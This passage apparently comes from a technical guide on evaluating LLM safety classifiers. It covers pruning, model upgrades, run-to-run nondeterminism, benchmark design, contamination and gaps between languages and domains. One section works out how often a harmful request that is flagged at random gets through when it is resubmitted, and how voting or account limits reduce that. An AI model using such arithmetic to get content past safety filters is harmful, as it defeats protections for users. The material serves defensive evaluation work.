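Three of the four changes that Li and colleagues tested added more refusals than they removed, so their figures don't support their conclusion that compression systematically degrades safety. But averages hide large differences between models. When 20% of the weights were pruned, Llama-3.2-1B lost 14 refusals and Gemma-2-2B lost only 2.

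Keyword scoring makes even the direction of these changes uncertain. The detector counted any reply containing words such as "illegal" or "dangerous" as a refusal, so a model that answered a harmful request and added a warning would be scored as safe. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which a detector missed one model family's refusals because the models wrote them with a curly apostrophe.

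*Pruning for Protection* (2024) found that pruning (removing) 10% to 30% of the weights in the attention layers, the parts of a model that relate words to one another, made three chat models more resistant to jailbreaks. Pruning other layers helped less.

These experiments pruned finished models without further training. Guard developers can instead prune a model first and then train it to classify. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* describes starting from Llama 4 Scout, whose layers each contain one shared "expert" network and sixteen specialised ones. Meta deleted the specialised experts and the routers that chose between them, then fine-tuned what remained as a safety classifier. Because the model had not yet learned this task when Meta pruned it, the risks of pruning a finished guard don't apply in the same way.

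### Replacing the model

A newer guard model may have a different policy as well as different weights. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) gave three generations of Llama Guard the same 669,280 prompts, each asking for an article that presented a false claim as true. The table gives the share flagged in four of the eight languages tested.

| Language | Llama Guard 1 | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 |
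|---|---|---|---|
| **English** | 4.2% | 6.1% | 42.6% |
| **Arabic** | 5.5% | 5.0% | 46.7% |
| **Urdu** | 0.7% | 10.2% | 50.3% |
| **Igbo** | 1.4% | 2.4% | 9.1% |

Khan and colleagues attribute the jump mainly to a defamation category that Meta added in Llama Guard 3. An operator who upgraded for better accuracy would also have adopted a new rule. In a satire-writing service, for example, the upgrade might block many requests the operator wanted to allow.

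Under Meta's policy, the guards were right to leave some of the prompts unflagged. Khan and colleagues wanted them to flag every prompt, but Meta defines defamation as verifiably false statements likely to injure a living person's reputation. Many of the prompts make false claims about countries or the economy, which no category clearly covers. The large number of prompts also overstates their variety, because they all come from 440 templates filled with different names.

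The experiment included no benign prompts, so it can't show whether Llama Guard 3 became better at recognising falsehoods or just more likely to flag requests for news articles. Meta reports a much lower false-positive rate for Llama Guard 3 than for Llama Guard 2 on an internal test. Both findings can be true, because the two tests contain different requests. An operator can't predict from either test how the model would classify its own traffic.

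The next upgrade, to Llama Guard 4, had more mixed results. On Meta's internal test of model responses, it caught 69% of violations in English, 4 points more than Llama Guard 3, and its false-positive rate fell by 3 points to 11%. In other languages it caught 43%, 2 points less than Llama Guard 3, and its false-positive rate fell by 1 point to 3%. F1 for those languages didn't change, so an operator who looked only at F1 would not have known that the new guard missed more violations.

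Replacing a prompted general-purpose model can have larger effects, because the operator wrote and tested the prompt with the old model. In Hu's test, Llama flagged almost every harmless XSTest request, while OLMo flagged fewer than one in ten with the same prompt. Two releases from one developer would probably differ less than these models, which come from different developers. But a prompt tuned to restrain an overcautious model could still make its successor too permissive.

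### Updates to hosted models

A provider that hosts a model can replace its weights while keeping the same name and interface, so the operator's own records don't show when the change happened. The operator's prompt, parser and threshold are then still tuned to the old model. The new model may apply an ambiguous rule differently or word its verdict in a way the parser can't handle. Its scores may also follow a different scale, so that a threshold of 2 flags far more or far fewer requests.

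Choosing a fixed, dated version of the model, where the provider offers one, prevents planned replacements, but the software and hardware that run the model may still change. Blagojevich and Sunderland measured the effect of changing how a model is run while its 16-bit weights stay the same. Switching between serving programs changed 6 to 16 of 2,400 decisions, and processing eight inputs at a time instead of one changed 8 to 15. One software library used different versions of a calculation depending on which other packages were installed, without reporting which version it used. This changed 10 to 14 decisions.

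These effects are much smaller than those of 4-bit quantization, but a provider could also quantize a hosted model to save money, and the operator would have no direct way to tell. To detect such changes, the operator can send the classifier the same labelled requests every day, including some close to the threshold, and record the verdicts and, if the provider supplies them, the scores. A general rise or fall in the scores can reveal an update before many verdicts change.

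The alarm needs some tolerance, because scores can change slightly even when the model is unchanged. When Blagojevich and Sunderland restarted a server running the 16-bit version of Clef with identical settings, the scores changed for 93% of the inputs, but only 4 of the 2,400 decisions changed.

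## Repeated runs of the same classifier on the same requests

A classifier can give the same request different labels on different runs, even if its prompt and weights haven't changed. An operator who doesn't know how often this happens can't tell label changes caused by an edit from those that would have happened anyway.

### Random choice of the label

To turn a model's token probabilities into text, many services choose each token at random in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature, T, divides the scores before this draw, much as temperature scaling does for calibration. For a classifier that writes only a label, a request with score s gets flagged with probability

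P(flag) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s/T))

If the classifier gives a 90% probability to the label "violation", it flags the request in 90% of runs at a temperature of 1 and in 98.8% of runs at 0.5. At 0, the software always takes the more probable label, so the randomness should disappear.

Operators can't always set the temperature to 0. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) had to leave OpenAI's GPT-5 models at the provider's default setting in *BELLS-O*, a benchmark of 33 guards and general models used as classifiers. Sampling matters more for a classifier that reasons before giving its verdict, because it draws every word of its reasoning at random and an early draw can lead to a different verdict.

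### Rounding and the server's other requests

Even at temperature 0, the scores can change slightly between runs. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the order varies. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch and, for speed, splits the model's long sums differently depending on the size of the batch. A request's score can therefore depend on how many other requests arrive at the same time, but not on their content.

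The company asked a large Qwen3 model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct texts. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 responses. At the 103rd, 992 responses gave his birthplace as "Queens" and 8 as "New York City". When the company used replacement software that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 responses were identical.

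Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) also varied the hardware in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. They ran four models at temperature 0 with two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. Across these 12 combinations, one reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a mathematics test, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. The test has only 30 problems, so 9 points is about three answers. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.0 points, hardly more than the 0.8 points of a similar model that doesn't reason at length.

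Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to the timing of parallel calculations within the GPU. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation for ordinary language model inference, pointing out that repeating the same matrix multiplication on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time. If the lab is right, an evaluator who sends the same requests in the same batches to the same machine should get identical scores. The test would then be more repeatable than the live service, where traffic keeps changing the batch size.

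Both remedies slow the model down or use more memory. Thinking Machines Lab's software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. Yuan and colleagues found that calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones nearly eliminated the variation but doubled both memory use and running time. They also built a version that needs a third less memory than the 32-bit one. Fixing the order of addition on one type of GPU doesn't make the results match those from another type, and *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) aims to solve this problem.

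Few operators of request classifiers need any of this. Rounding changes a one-word verdict only if the score is almost exactly at the threshold, and batch size made little difference in Blagojevich and Sunderland's tests.

### Measured flip rates

Published flip rates range from almost zero to 28%, partly because researchers count flips differently. If a classifier flags a request in 90% of runs, researchers could report its flip rate as 10% (the share of runs that differ from the majority verdict), 18% (the chance that two runs disagree), or 41% (the chance that five runs are not unanimous).

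*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used the first measure. Two OpenAI models judged which of two answers was better on 29 tasks, with 50 runs per task at temperature 1 and 10 runs per task at temperature 0.

| Judge | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 13.9% | 7.9% |

A few tasks account for most of the flips. The median task had a flip rate of 4% or 6%, depending on the judge, while 8 of the 29 exceeded 20%. These rates are probably much higher than a request classifier's would be, because Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of answers that were close in quality. The order of the two answers also varied at random between runs, so some flips may reflect the order rather than chance. One task had a flip rate of 50% even at temperature 0, which an order effect could easily produce.

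Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, studied whether chat models refuse harmful requests. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 such requests five times at each of four temperatures, and another model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Larsen counted a request as flipping if even one label differed. Across all 20 runs, 18% to 28% of requests flipped, depending on the model. Across the five runs at temperature 0, 5% to 12% flipped.

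Some of those flips came from the labelling model. For 154 requests, Qwen2.5-7B gave identical answers in all five runs at temperature 0, yet the labels differed for 9 of them. Using three labels also adds flips that a two-way classifier couldn't make. When Larsen merged partial compliance with refusal, the average share of requests that flipped across all 20 runs fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

Direct tests of classifiers found much less variation. Hu repeated Safety-Flag's temperature-0 verdicts with three random seeds, in 25 combinations of model and dataset. The standard deviation of the miss rate and the false-positive rate was at most 1.2 percentage points, and the median standard deviation was zero. Flips in opposite directions could cancel out in these rates, but there were probably few flips because the median was zero.

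In the most relevant test, Waibl and colleagues ran nearly every classifier five times on the same 1,400 requests. Across these runs and similar ones on model responses, the standard deviation of accuracy never exceeded 0.74 points. The catch rates of several guards, including WildGuard and Qwen3Guard-8B, stayed the same to within a tenth of a point from run to run. The average catch rate had an uncertainty of ±0.6 points for both GPT-5.2, which ran with default sampling, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is a reasoning model.

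Most of the gap between these results and the first two comes from the length of the output and the choice of requests. Randomness has little effect on a one-word verdict at temperature 0, but a long reply can diverge at hundreds of points. Waibl and colleagues also removed every borderline case from their set, and the verdicts on those are the most likely to flip. They warn that jailbreaks, which they ran only once, may vary more. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* used less clear-cut cases and found that repeated verdicts from the same judge disagreed up to 6.8% of the time. An operator should expect a rate between these figures and has to measure it on its own requests.

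### Differences between requests and between runs

Repeating a test seems an obvious way to make its result more precise, but it helps less than one might expect. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variance of a test result into one part due to the choice of questions and another due to the model's varying answers. Applied to the miss rate, let pᵢ be the probability that the classifier misses violating request i in a single run. The variance between requests, B, is the variance of pᵢ across requests. The variance within requests, W, is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). With N requests and K runs of each,

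standard error = √[ (B + W/K) / N ]

More runs reduce only the second part.

Suppose a test set has 500 violating requests. The classifier always misses 30 of them, always catches 430, and misses the other 40 half the time. Its miss rate is 10%, B is 0.07 and W is 0.02.

| Test | Classifier calls | Standard error of the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| **500 requests, one run** | 500 | 1.34 points |
| **500 requests, ten runs** | 5,000 | 1.20 points |
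| **500 requests, unlimited runs** | Unlimited | 1.18 points |
| **1,000 requests, one run** | 1,000 | 0.95 points |

Doubling the number of requests reduces the standard error far more than running the original ones ten times, and it takes a fifth of the calls. However, labelled violations are harder to get than extra calls. If one request in a thousand is a violation, finding 500 more in live traffic means searching about half a million requests. Evaluators may therefore be tempted to repeat runs instead. If they treat the resulting 5,000 verdicts as 5,000 separate requests, they will report a standard error of 0.42 points, about a third of the true figure.

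Waibl and colleagues also found in practice that, for every classifier they repeated, the limited number of requests caused more uncertainty than variation between runs. Several classifiers flagged none of the 300 benign requests in any run, but their true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.3%, or about 13,000 false alarms a day in a service with a million daily requests. Only testing on more benign requests could rule out a rate that high.

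The formula also leaves out the choice of prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds a separate term for wording. Averaging over different prompts can reduce this term, but repeating one prompt can't.

### The noise level for an edit

Repeats are much more useful for judging an edit. Two runs of the unchanged classifier in the example would disagree on about 20 of the 500 requests, all of them among the 40 unstable ones. The difference between their miss rates would have a standard deviation of 0.89 points, so about 95% of the time it would fall within 1.75 points of zero. If an operator edits the prompt, runs each version once and sees the miss rate fall by 1 point, the edit may have had no effect. With ten runs of each version, chance differences would mostly stay within 0.55 points.

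Repetition helps here because both versions classify the same requests. A request that both versions always miss adds nothing to the difference between them, so much of the variance between requests cancels out. Wang found that in paired comparisons like this, the variation among a model's answers to the same question usually outweighed the variation between questions. On a set of 164 programming problems, averaging over repeated answers reduced the smallest detectable difference between two typical models from about 8 points to between 2 and 4. However, Wang's models wrote long answers with a lot of randomness, and one run is enough for a guard that returns the same verdict every time.

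The repeats should cover the conditions under which the classifier will work. Ten runs in a row on a quiet server may all use the same batch size, so they won't show how results change when the server is busy. Results can change more over longer periods. Waibl and colleagues compared their results with a single run from about six months earlier and found that GPT-5.2's catch rate was 4.3 points lower, many times its variation between repeated runs. ThinkGuard's was 9.0 points higher. The researchers ran ThinkGuard themselves, so part of the change probably came from the test set-up rather than the models.

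### Finding unstable requests

Repeated runs can also identify requests whose labels depend on chance. Five runs have a 94% chance of producing both labels for a request that the classifier flags half the time, but only a 41% chance for a request that it flags 90% of the time. If a one-word classifier provides scores, an operator can skip the repeats, because the scores already give the probability of each label.

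When a request's label changes between runs, the rule is often unclear. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed. With Llama-3.1-8B, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, and none of the 15 about self-harm were. Zhang's reworded prompts also changed the most verdicts in the copyright category. An operator who finds a group of unstable requests can clarify the rule or send those requests to a person. But stability is not evidence that a label is right. In the worked example, the classifier misses the same 30 requests on every run.

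### Majority voting

If a classifier's verdict on the same request varies between runs, an operator can run it several times and take the majority verdict. If the classifier flags a particular violation in 90% of runs, a majority vote of three runs will catch it 97.2% of the time.

Extra runs help less on harder cases. In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. It took about 3 runs to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%. For the less stable half of the tasks, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and even 50 didn't reach 95%. In Larsen's tests of Llama-3.1-8B, a single run at temperature 0 matched the majority of five 98.7% of the time, so voting could improve little.

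These figures measure agreement with the classifier's own majority verdict, which may be wrong. Voting makes each request's usual verdict more frequent, even when it is wrong. If the classifier flags a violation in 40% of runs, a majority vote over eleven runs lowers the chance of catching it to 25%. In the worked example, voting would leave the expected miss rate at 10%, since the classifier would still miss the same 30 requests every time and the other 40 half the time.

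An operator more worried about misses could flag a request if any of three runs flags it. The miss rate in the example would fall to 7%, but the false-positive rate could nearly triple. If the classifier has a threshold, lowering it makes a similar trade with a single call.

For a classifier that writes only a label, voting is also a wasteful substitute for temperature 0. The majority label across a very large number of random draws is the more probable label, which temperature 0 returns in one call. Voting is more useful for a classifier that reasons, because a vote draws on several lines of reasoning, while temperature 0 follows only one.

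### Resubmitting a flagged request

A user whose request gets blocked can send it again. If the classifier flags each attempt independently with probability q, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is 1 − qⁿ.

| Share of runs in which the classifier flags the request | Chance of passing at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|
| **99.9%** | 1.0% |
| **99%** | 9.6% |
| **90%** | 65% |
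| **50%** | 99.9% |

A 90% catch rate therefore offers little protection against a persistent attacker if each verdict is independently random. Suppose one classifier always misses the same 10% of violating requests, and another has a 10% chance of missing any violating request each time it runs. Testing each request once gives both classifiers an expected miss rate of 10%. If an attacker tries each request ten times, the first classifier lets through 10% of the requests at least once, and the second lets through 65%. The classifier in the worked example would let through 14%, which includes the 30 requests it always misses and nearly all of the 40 unstable ones.

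Larsen estimated the same risk for chat models. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, the model complied fully at least once in 20 runs. For those combinations, the median expected number of attempts before the first success was two. But the 20 runs covered four temperatures, and an attacker usually can't choose the temperature.

Temperature 0 removes most of this opportunity, because an identical request will get the same verdict again unless its score is close enough to the threshold for rounding to matter. A vote of three reduces the 65% to 25%. An operator can also limit the number of attempts. If the service suspends an account after three flagged requests, an attacker whose request has a 90% chance of being flagged has only a 27% chance of getting through before the suspension.

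## What labelled benchmarks show about a classifier

Repeated runs show how consistently a classifier labels a request, but not whether the label is correct. To measure the classifier's miss rate and false-positive rate, an evaluator needs requests whose correct labels are known. Most published comparisons use public sets of such requests, called benchmarks. The scores depend heavily on which requests the set contains and whose policy the labels follow.

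### Building a labelled test set

A useful test set contains violating requests, ordinary benign requests and benign requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. The last group shows whether the classifier responds to what the user wants or only to alarming words. XSTest, for example, has 250 harmless prompts with words that are common in harmful ones, plus 200 unsafe prompts.

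Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built the *POLY-GUARD* benchmark from more than 150 policy documents in eight domains, including finance, law and social media. They used GPT-4o to extract over 1,000 rules, then had language models with weak safety training write examples that broke each rule. Further prompting turned these into benign examples on the same topics. Because each label is tied to a rule, an evaluator can see which rules a classifier fails to apply.

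Prompts written by language models tend to be clean and uniform, so classifiers look more accurate on them than they would on real traffic. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report by the company Astroware on its own guard model, describes this problem.

Combining existing datasets is cheaper, but their labels follow different policies. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) merges nine datasets into one scheme with 15 categories of harm. Mapping the old labels directly onto the new scheme caused mismatches, so the researchers relabelled everything. In the first round, they accepted a label only if three language models agreed on both the verdict and the categories, which settled 20,133 items. Keeping only these unanimous items would make the test easier, because models tend to disagree on borderline cases.

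### How the mix determines the score

A classifier that flags everything has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of test items that are violations. This F1 is 13% if 7% of the items are violations, 67% if half are and 95% if 90% are.

*Baszta* reports that on Gadzi Język, a Polish set of harmful prompts, a classifier that gives every prompt the single label "crime" scores an F1 of 91.0%, pooled over categories. The Baszta classifier scored 92.9%, and Sójka, a competing classifier, scored 90.3%. With thresholds tuned on Gadzi Język, the Baszta classifier flagged every safe text in another test set. Retuning the thresholds on a balanced set cut the false-positive rate to 5.5% but lowered F1 on Gadzi Język from 93.2% to 77.8%.

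A classifier's measured false-positive rate also depends on the mix of benign requests. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of ordinary requests and 30% of harmless requests that look dangerous. Its false-positive rate is 15.5% on a test set with equal numbers of each, but 1.3% in traffic where one benign request in a hundred looks dangerous. Reporting the two rates separately avoids this dependence on the mix.

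### Safety-Flag

Hu's Safety-Flag, published in September 2026, contains 198 to 200 items from each of seven public benchmarks. About half the items are harmful, so a model can't score well by flagging everything.

| Source | Items | What counts as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **BeaverTails** | Requests with a model's reply | Any of 14 types of harm |
| **XSTest** | Requests | Unsafe counterparts of harmless requests |
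| **Ethics** | Descriptions of actions | Immoral actions |
| **WildGuard** | Requests, some adversarial | Harmful requests |
| **Aegis** | Requests and conversations | Violations of a detailed safety policy |
| **ToxiChat** | Queries and dialogues | Toxic content |
| **ToxiGen** | Statements about groups of people | Toxicity ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 |

Safety-Flag tests content moderation in general, and only some of its items are requests. It also leaves out ToxiGen statements with a middle rating of 3, which are probably among the hardest to classify.

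Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of benign items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of benign items and missed 54% of harmful ones. These are averages, and the rates varied widely between source datasets. OLMo missed 16% of harmful items from XSTest but 94% from BeaverTails, and Mistral-7B flagged 22% of benign items from BeaverTails but 65% from Aegis. The ranking of the models stayed the same when any one dataset was dropped. All these rates come from a single prompt, and rewording it changed some of them greatly.

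Hu also tested four guard models, leaving out Ethics because moral judgment is outside their purpose. The table compares them with the general models on the other six sources.

| System | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Average of six general models** | 33% | 18% |
| **Qwen2.5-32B, the most accurate general model** | 20% | 9% |
| **WildGuard 7B** | 13% | 11% |
| **Aegis 7B** | 19% | 17% |
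| **Llama Guard 3 8B** | 5% | 35% |
| **ShieldGemma 9B** | 4% | 50% |

All four guards raised fewer false alarms than the general models did on average, although Llama-3.1-8B inflates that average, which is 23% without it. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma also missed far more harmful items. ShieldGemma, with its narrow policy, missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails. The guards don't seem much better at telling harmful items from benign ones. Sensitivity (d′), roughly estimated from these rates, is 1.8 to 2.4 for the guards and 2.2 for Qwen2.5-32B, a much larger model. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma differ from Qwen2.5-32B mainly because they have a higher threshold for flagging.

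### Sending uncertain cases to a person

An operator can let the classifier decide the clear cases and send the rest to a reviewer. To test this, Hu ranked items by the model's confidence in its chosen label, set aside those with the lowest confidence and measured the error rate on the remainder. The last column, calculated from these error rates, gives the share of all errors that fell in the lowest-confidence fifth of items.

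| Model | Error rate, no review | 20% reviewed | 50% reviewed | Mistakes in the least confident fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-32B** | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% | 57% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% | 47% |
| **Gemma-2-9B** | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% | 42% |
| **Mistral-7B** | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% | 34% |
| **OLMo-2-7B** | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% | 28% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% | 25% |

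A random fifth of the items would contain 20% of the mistakes, so OLMo's and Llama's confidence gave a reviewer little help in finding them. Good calibration doesn't fix this, since OLMo had the lowest calibration error of the five models in Hu's main ranking but benefited least from review of half the items. Temperature scaling can't help because it doesn't change how the items rank by confidence.

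For all six models, token probabilities identified mistakes better than the confidence the model stated in words. Agreement among five sampled answers was usually the worst of the three confidence signals, so repeated runs are a poor way to choose cases for review if the classifier provides scores.

The test measures accuracy only on the decisions left to the model, not on those sent to reviewers. It also assumes a large review team. For a service with a million requests a day, reviewing a fifth of them would mean 200,000 decisions daily, and any request the model missed with high confidence would still never reach a reviewer.

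### Test items seen in training

A classifier that saw the test items during training may have memorised their labels, a problem known as contamination. *Baszta* reports that 899 of the 900 items in PL-Guard, a Polish benchmark, were in its classifier's training data. The classifier detected unsafe PL-Guard items with an F1 of 99.7% and flagged 1% of safe ones, but the paper discards this result. On four other Polish benchmarks, after any exact copies of training items were removed, F1 was between 56% and 67%. Those benchmarks test different tasks, so memorisation may not explain the whole gap.

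An operator can't run this check on a guard whose training data is secret, but can test the guard on new prompts. Richard Young's *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (November 2025) tested guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

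However, about 38% of the public prompts are benign, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. Miss rates calculated from the paper's totals allow a fairer comparison. They are shown as ranges because they depend on how many of those 10 benign prompts each guard classified correctly.

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Miss rate, public | Miss rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3Guard-8B** | 91.0% | 33.8% | 9–10% | 64–71% |
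| **WildGuard-7B** | 87.1% | 41.5% | 15–16% | 56–63% |
| **Llama Guard 3 8B** | 51.1% | 24.8% | 78–79% | 73–81% |
| **Granite Guardian 3.2 5B** | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 47–54% |

Qwen3Guard and WildGuard missed a far larger share of the new attacks than of the harmful prompts in the public set. Llama Guard 3's 26-point drop in accuracy comes almost entirely from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts, since it missed nearly four-fifths of the harmful prompts in the public set as well.

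Young acknowledges that the results don't prove contamination. The new prompts are also subtler, and many present a harmful aim as business or research. Some of their labels are debatable. One example of a hard-to-detect attack is a question about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and many policies would allow that question.

The paper recommends judging guards mainly by how well they generalise, but a guard with a small performance gap between the two prompt sets can still perform poorly. Granite Guardian 3.2 had the smallest gap because it missed about half of the harmful prompts in both sets. In 11% of cases, it also wrote a chatbot's answer instead of a verdict.

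New wording doesn't always make a test independent of the training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) explains that a private test set prevents direct leaks while it stays isolated, but a model may still have learned the source material or template behind a new item. For instance, models that do well on newly written word problems often fail when the names or numbers change. Similarly, a prompt that puts a new topic in a well-known jailbreak template mostly tests whether the classifier recognizes the template.

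Developers can cause a related leak when they split data into training and test sets. Astroware keeps each harmful prompt, its benign counterpart and all their translations in the same set. Otherwise, a guard could recognise a test item's topic from a counterpart or translation in the training data.

### Labels that follow another policy

A classifier can apply its own policy correctly and still score badly on a benchmark whose labels follow a different policy. BAN-PL, one of the Polish benchmarks in *Baszta*, contains posts from the social network Wykop.pl. Its "neutral" posts are those that moderators had not removed, and many contain profanity and insults. Baszta flagged 85.5% of them because its developers had trained it to detect harmful language, whether or not a moderator would remove it. Sójka, which was trained on social media posts labelled by the public, flagged 23.0% and had a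 higher F1. An operator whose policy allows swearing would count Baszta's flags on these posts as false alarms, but one whose policy forbids it might agree with many of them.

Differences in policy also complicate the comparison in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (2026). Artificial Analysis ran 7,232 prompts from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest through specialised guards, a moderation service and two general models. It made the comparison in partnership with Nvidia and included several of Nvidia's own guards, though it describes its analysis as independent.

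Artificial Analysis tested guards that have a built-in policy with that policy, and wrote a policy for guards that need one. One of Nvidia's guards has categories for profanity and copyright, which the policy written for gpt-oss-safeguard doesn't mention, but Artificial Analysis scored both guards against the same labels. Any difference between their scores may therefore partly reflect how closely each policy matches the labels.

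The headline score averages the F1 scores on the three datasets. Since ToxicChat has 5,083 prompts and XSTest has 450, each XSTest prompt counts about 11 times as much as each ToxicChat prompt. Only about 7% of ToxicChat prompts are toxic, so the same false-positive rate also lowers F1 more on ToxicChat than on XSTest. Artificial Analysis separately reports how much unsafe content each model caught and how much safe content it allowed, which is more useful to an operator than the headline score. It concludes that no guard is best for every product.

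### Disputed labels

Even people applying the same written policy sometimes disagree. In *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026), three annotators labelled model responses to attacks under one safety policy, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.79.

To check Safety-Flag's labels, Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 25 items from each of six sources. Their kappa with the benchmark's labels was 0.89 and 0.87 overall, but only 0.68 and 0.61 on Aegis, or about four or five disputed items out of 25. The kappa between the two models was still 0.91. Some Aegis labels may be wrong, or both models may apply a different standard for what is unsafe.

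Disputed labels can considerably change a classifier's apparent error rates. Astroware reviewed 1,420 apparent mistakes by its guards on English benchmarks and judged the benchmark label wrong in 51.5% of them. It judged the label wrong for 77% of the apparent misses, which included a request for a joke about men, but for only 3% of the false alarms. After it corrected the labels, the smaller HaloGuard's miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%, and its false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 3.2%.

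These corrected figures probably overstate the guard's accuracy. Astroware applied its own policy to its own model and reviewed only the items where the guard disagreed with the label. If benchmarks often label benign requests harmful, as the company argues, the guard has probably flagged some of those requests too. A full review would count them as false alarms.

Wrong labels may do less damage in training than in testing. When Na flipped training labels, a small guard model lost only about 0.8 points of F1 for every 10% flipped. In a test set with 10% of the labels wrong, even a perfect classifier would score only 90% accuracy.

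### Gaps between languages

A classifier's accuracy in English is a poor guide to its accuracy in other languages. The smaller HaloGuard wrongly flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indian and Nepali languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 4.3% in English. The English figure comes from different benchmarks, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Readers could not tell from the guard's average F1 of 86.1% across languages that it was unusable in some of them.

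Unbalanced training data can make a classifier flag harmless text because of its script. For an early version of the guard, Astroware translated only the harmful examples, and the guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It classified the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as unsafe with near certainty. Adding translated benign examples reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

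A guard can also miss more prompts in some languages than in others. In the misinformation test by Khan and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 flagged 9% of prompts in Igbo and 32% to 50% in the other seven languages. The prompts were the same in every language, so differences in content can't explain the gap. Bad translation is an unlikely cause, because the researchers translated the prompts by hand and outside speakers judged 98.6% of a sample of the Igbo names correct.

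### Gaps between domains

Kang and colleagues tested 19 guards on Poly-Guard. The table gives miss rates for five of them on rules covering messaging platforms, GDPR (the EU's data protection law), finance, code generation and cybersecurity.

| Guard | Messaging | GDPR | Finance | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama Guard 2** | 64% | 40% | 17% | 64% | 14% |
| **Llama Guard 3 8B** | 51% | 76% | 51% | 93% | 30% |
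| **Llama Guard 4** | 45% | 97% | 39% | 71% | 24% |
| **WildGuard** | 15% | 10% | 23% | 50% | 14% |
| **Granite Guardian 3B** | 18% | 12% | 14% | 45% | 10% |

An operator who replaced Llama Guard 2 with Llama Guard 4 would have caught more violations on a messaging platform but far fewer in finance or data protection. An average across domains would hide these opposite changes.

False alarms vary by domain as well. Granite Guardian 3B's precision, calculated from its F1 and recall, is about 95% in finance but only 63% in messaging. If the messaging test set was balanced, the model flagged nearly half of the benign messages.

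Some of the misses are violations that a guard's own policy doesn't cover, because developers didn't train the guards on Poly-Guard's rules. These still count as misses for a bank that has to enforce financial rules.

### A test set from the deployer's own policy

A private test set can measure whether a classifier enforces its operator's policy, because the labels come from that policy. For example, it can test whether an office assistant's classifier enforces a 30-day limit on keeping call recordings, which public benchmarks are unlikely to cover. It can also include the languages, subjects and harmless requests that sound alarming that the operator's users send.

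To build a labelled benchmark, the operator can write violating requests for each rule, pair each request with a benign counterpart, and then add ordinary requests. Two people should label every item independently, using only the policy text. If they disagree, the rule may be unclear, and rewriting it could help both the labellers and the classifier. The operator should report errors separately by rule, language and type of benign request, so that an improvement in one group doesn't hide more errors in another.

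Operators can contaminate their own tests by copying a test item into the prompt as a worked example. The classifier's answer to that item then no longer shows how it handles new requests. Repeatedly editing the prompt until the test score improves has the same effect more slowly. Operators can guard against both problems by keeping part of the test set unused until the final check before release.

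Public benchmarks are still useful for choosing which classifiers to test and for including attacks that the operator's staff might not think of. A private set is also limited by what its writers can imagine, so recorded traffic is a good source of further items. The set must also be large enough to detect the changes that matter, which can take thousands of items when the errors are rare.

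## Comparing the old and new versions statistically

An edited classifier will almost never get the same test score as the original, so an evaluator has to decide whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Many researchers skip this step. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

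### How many requests a test needs

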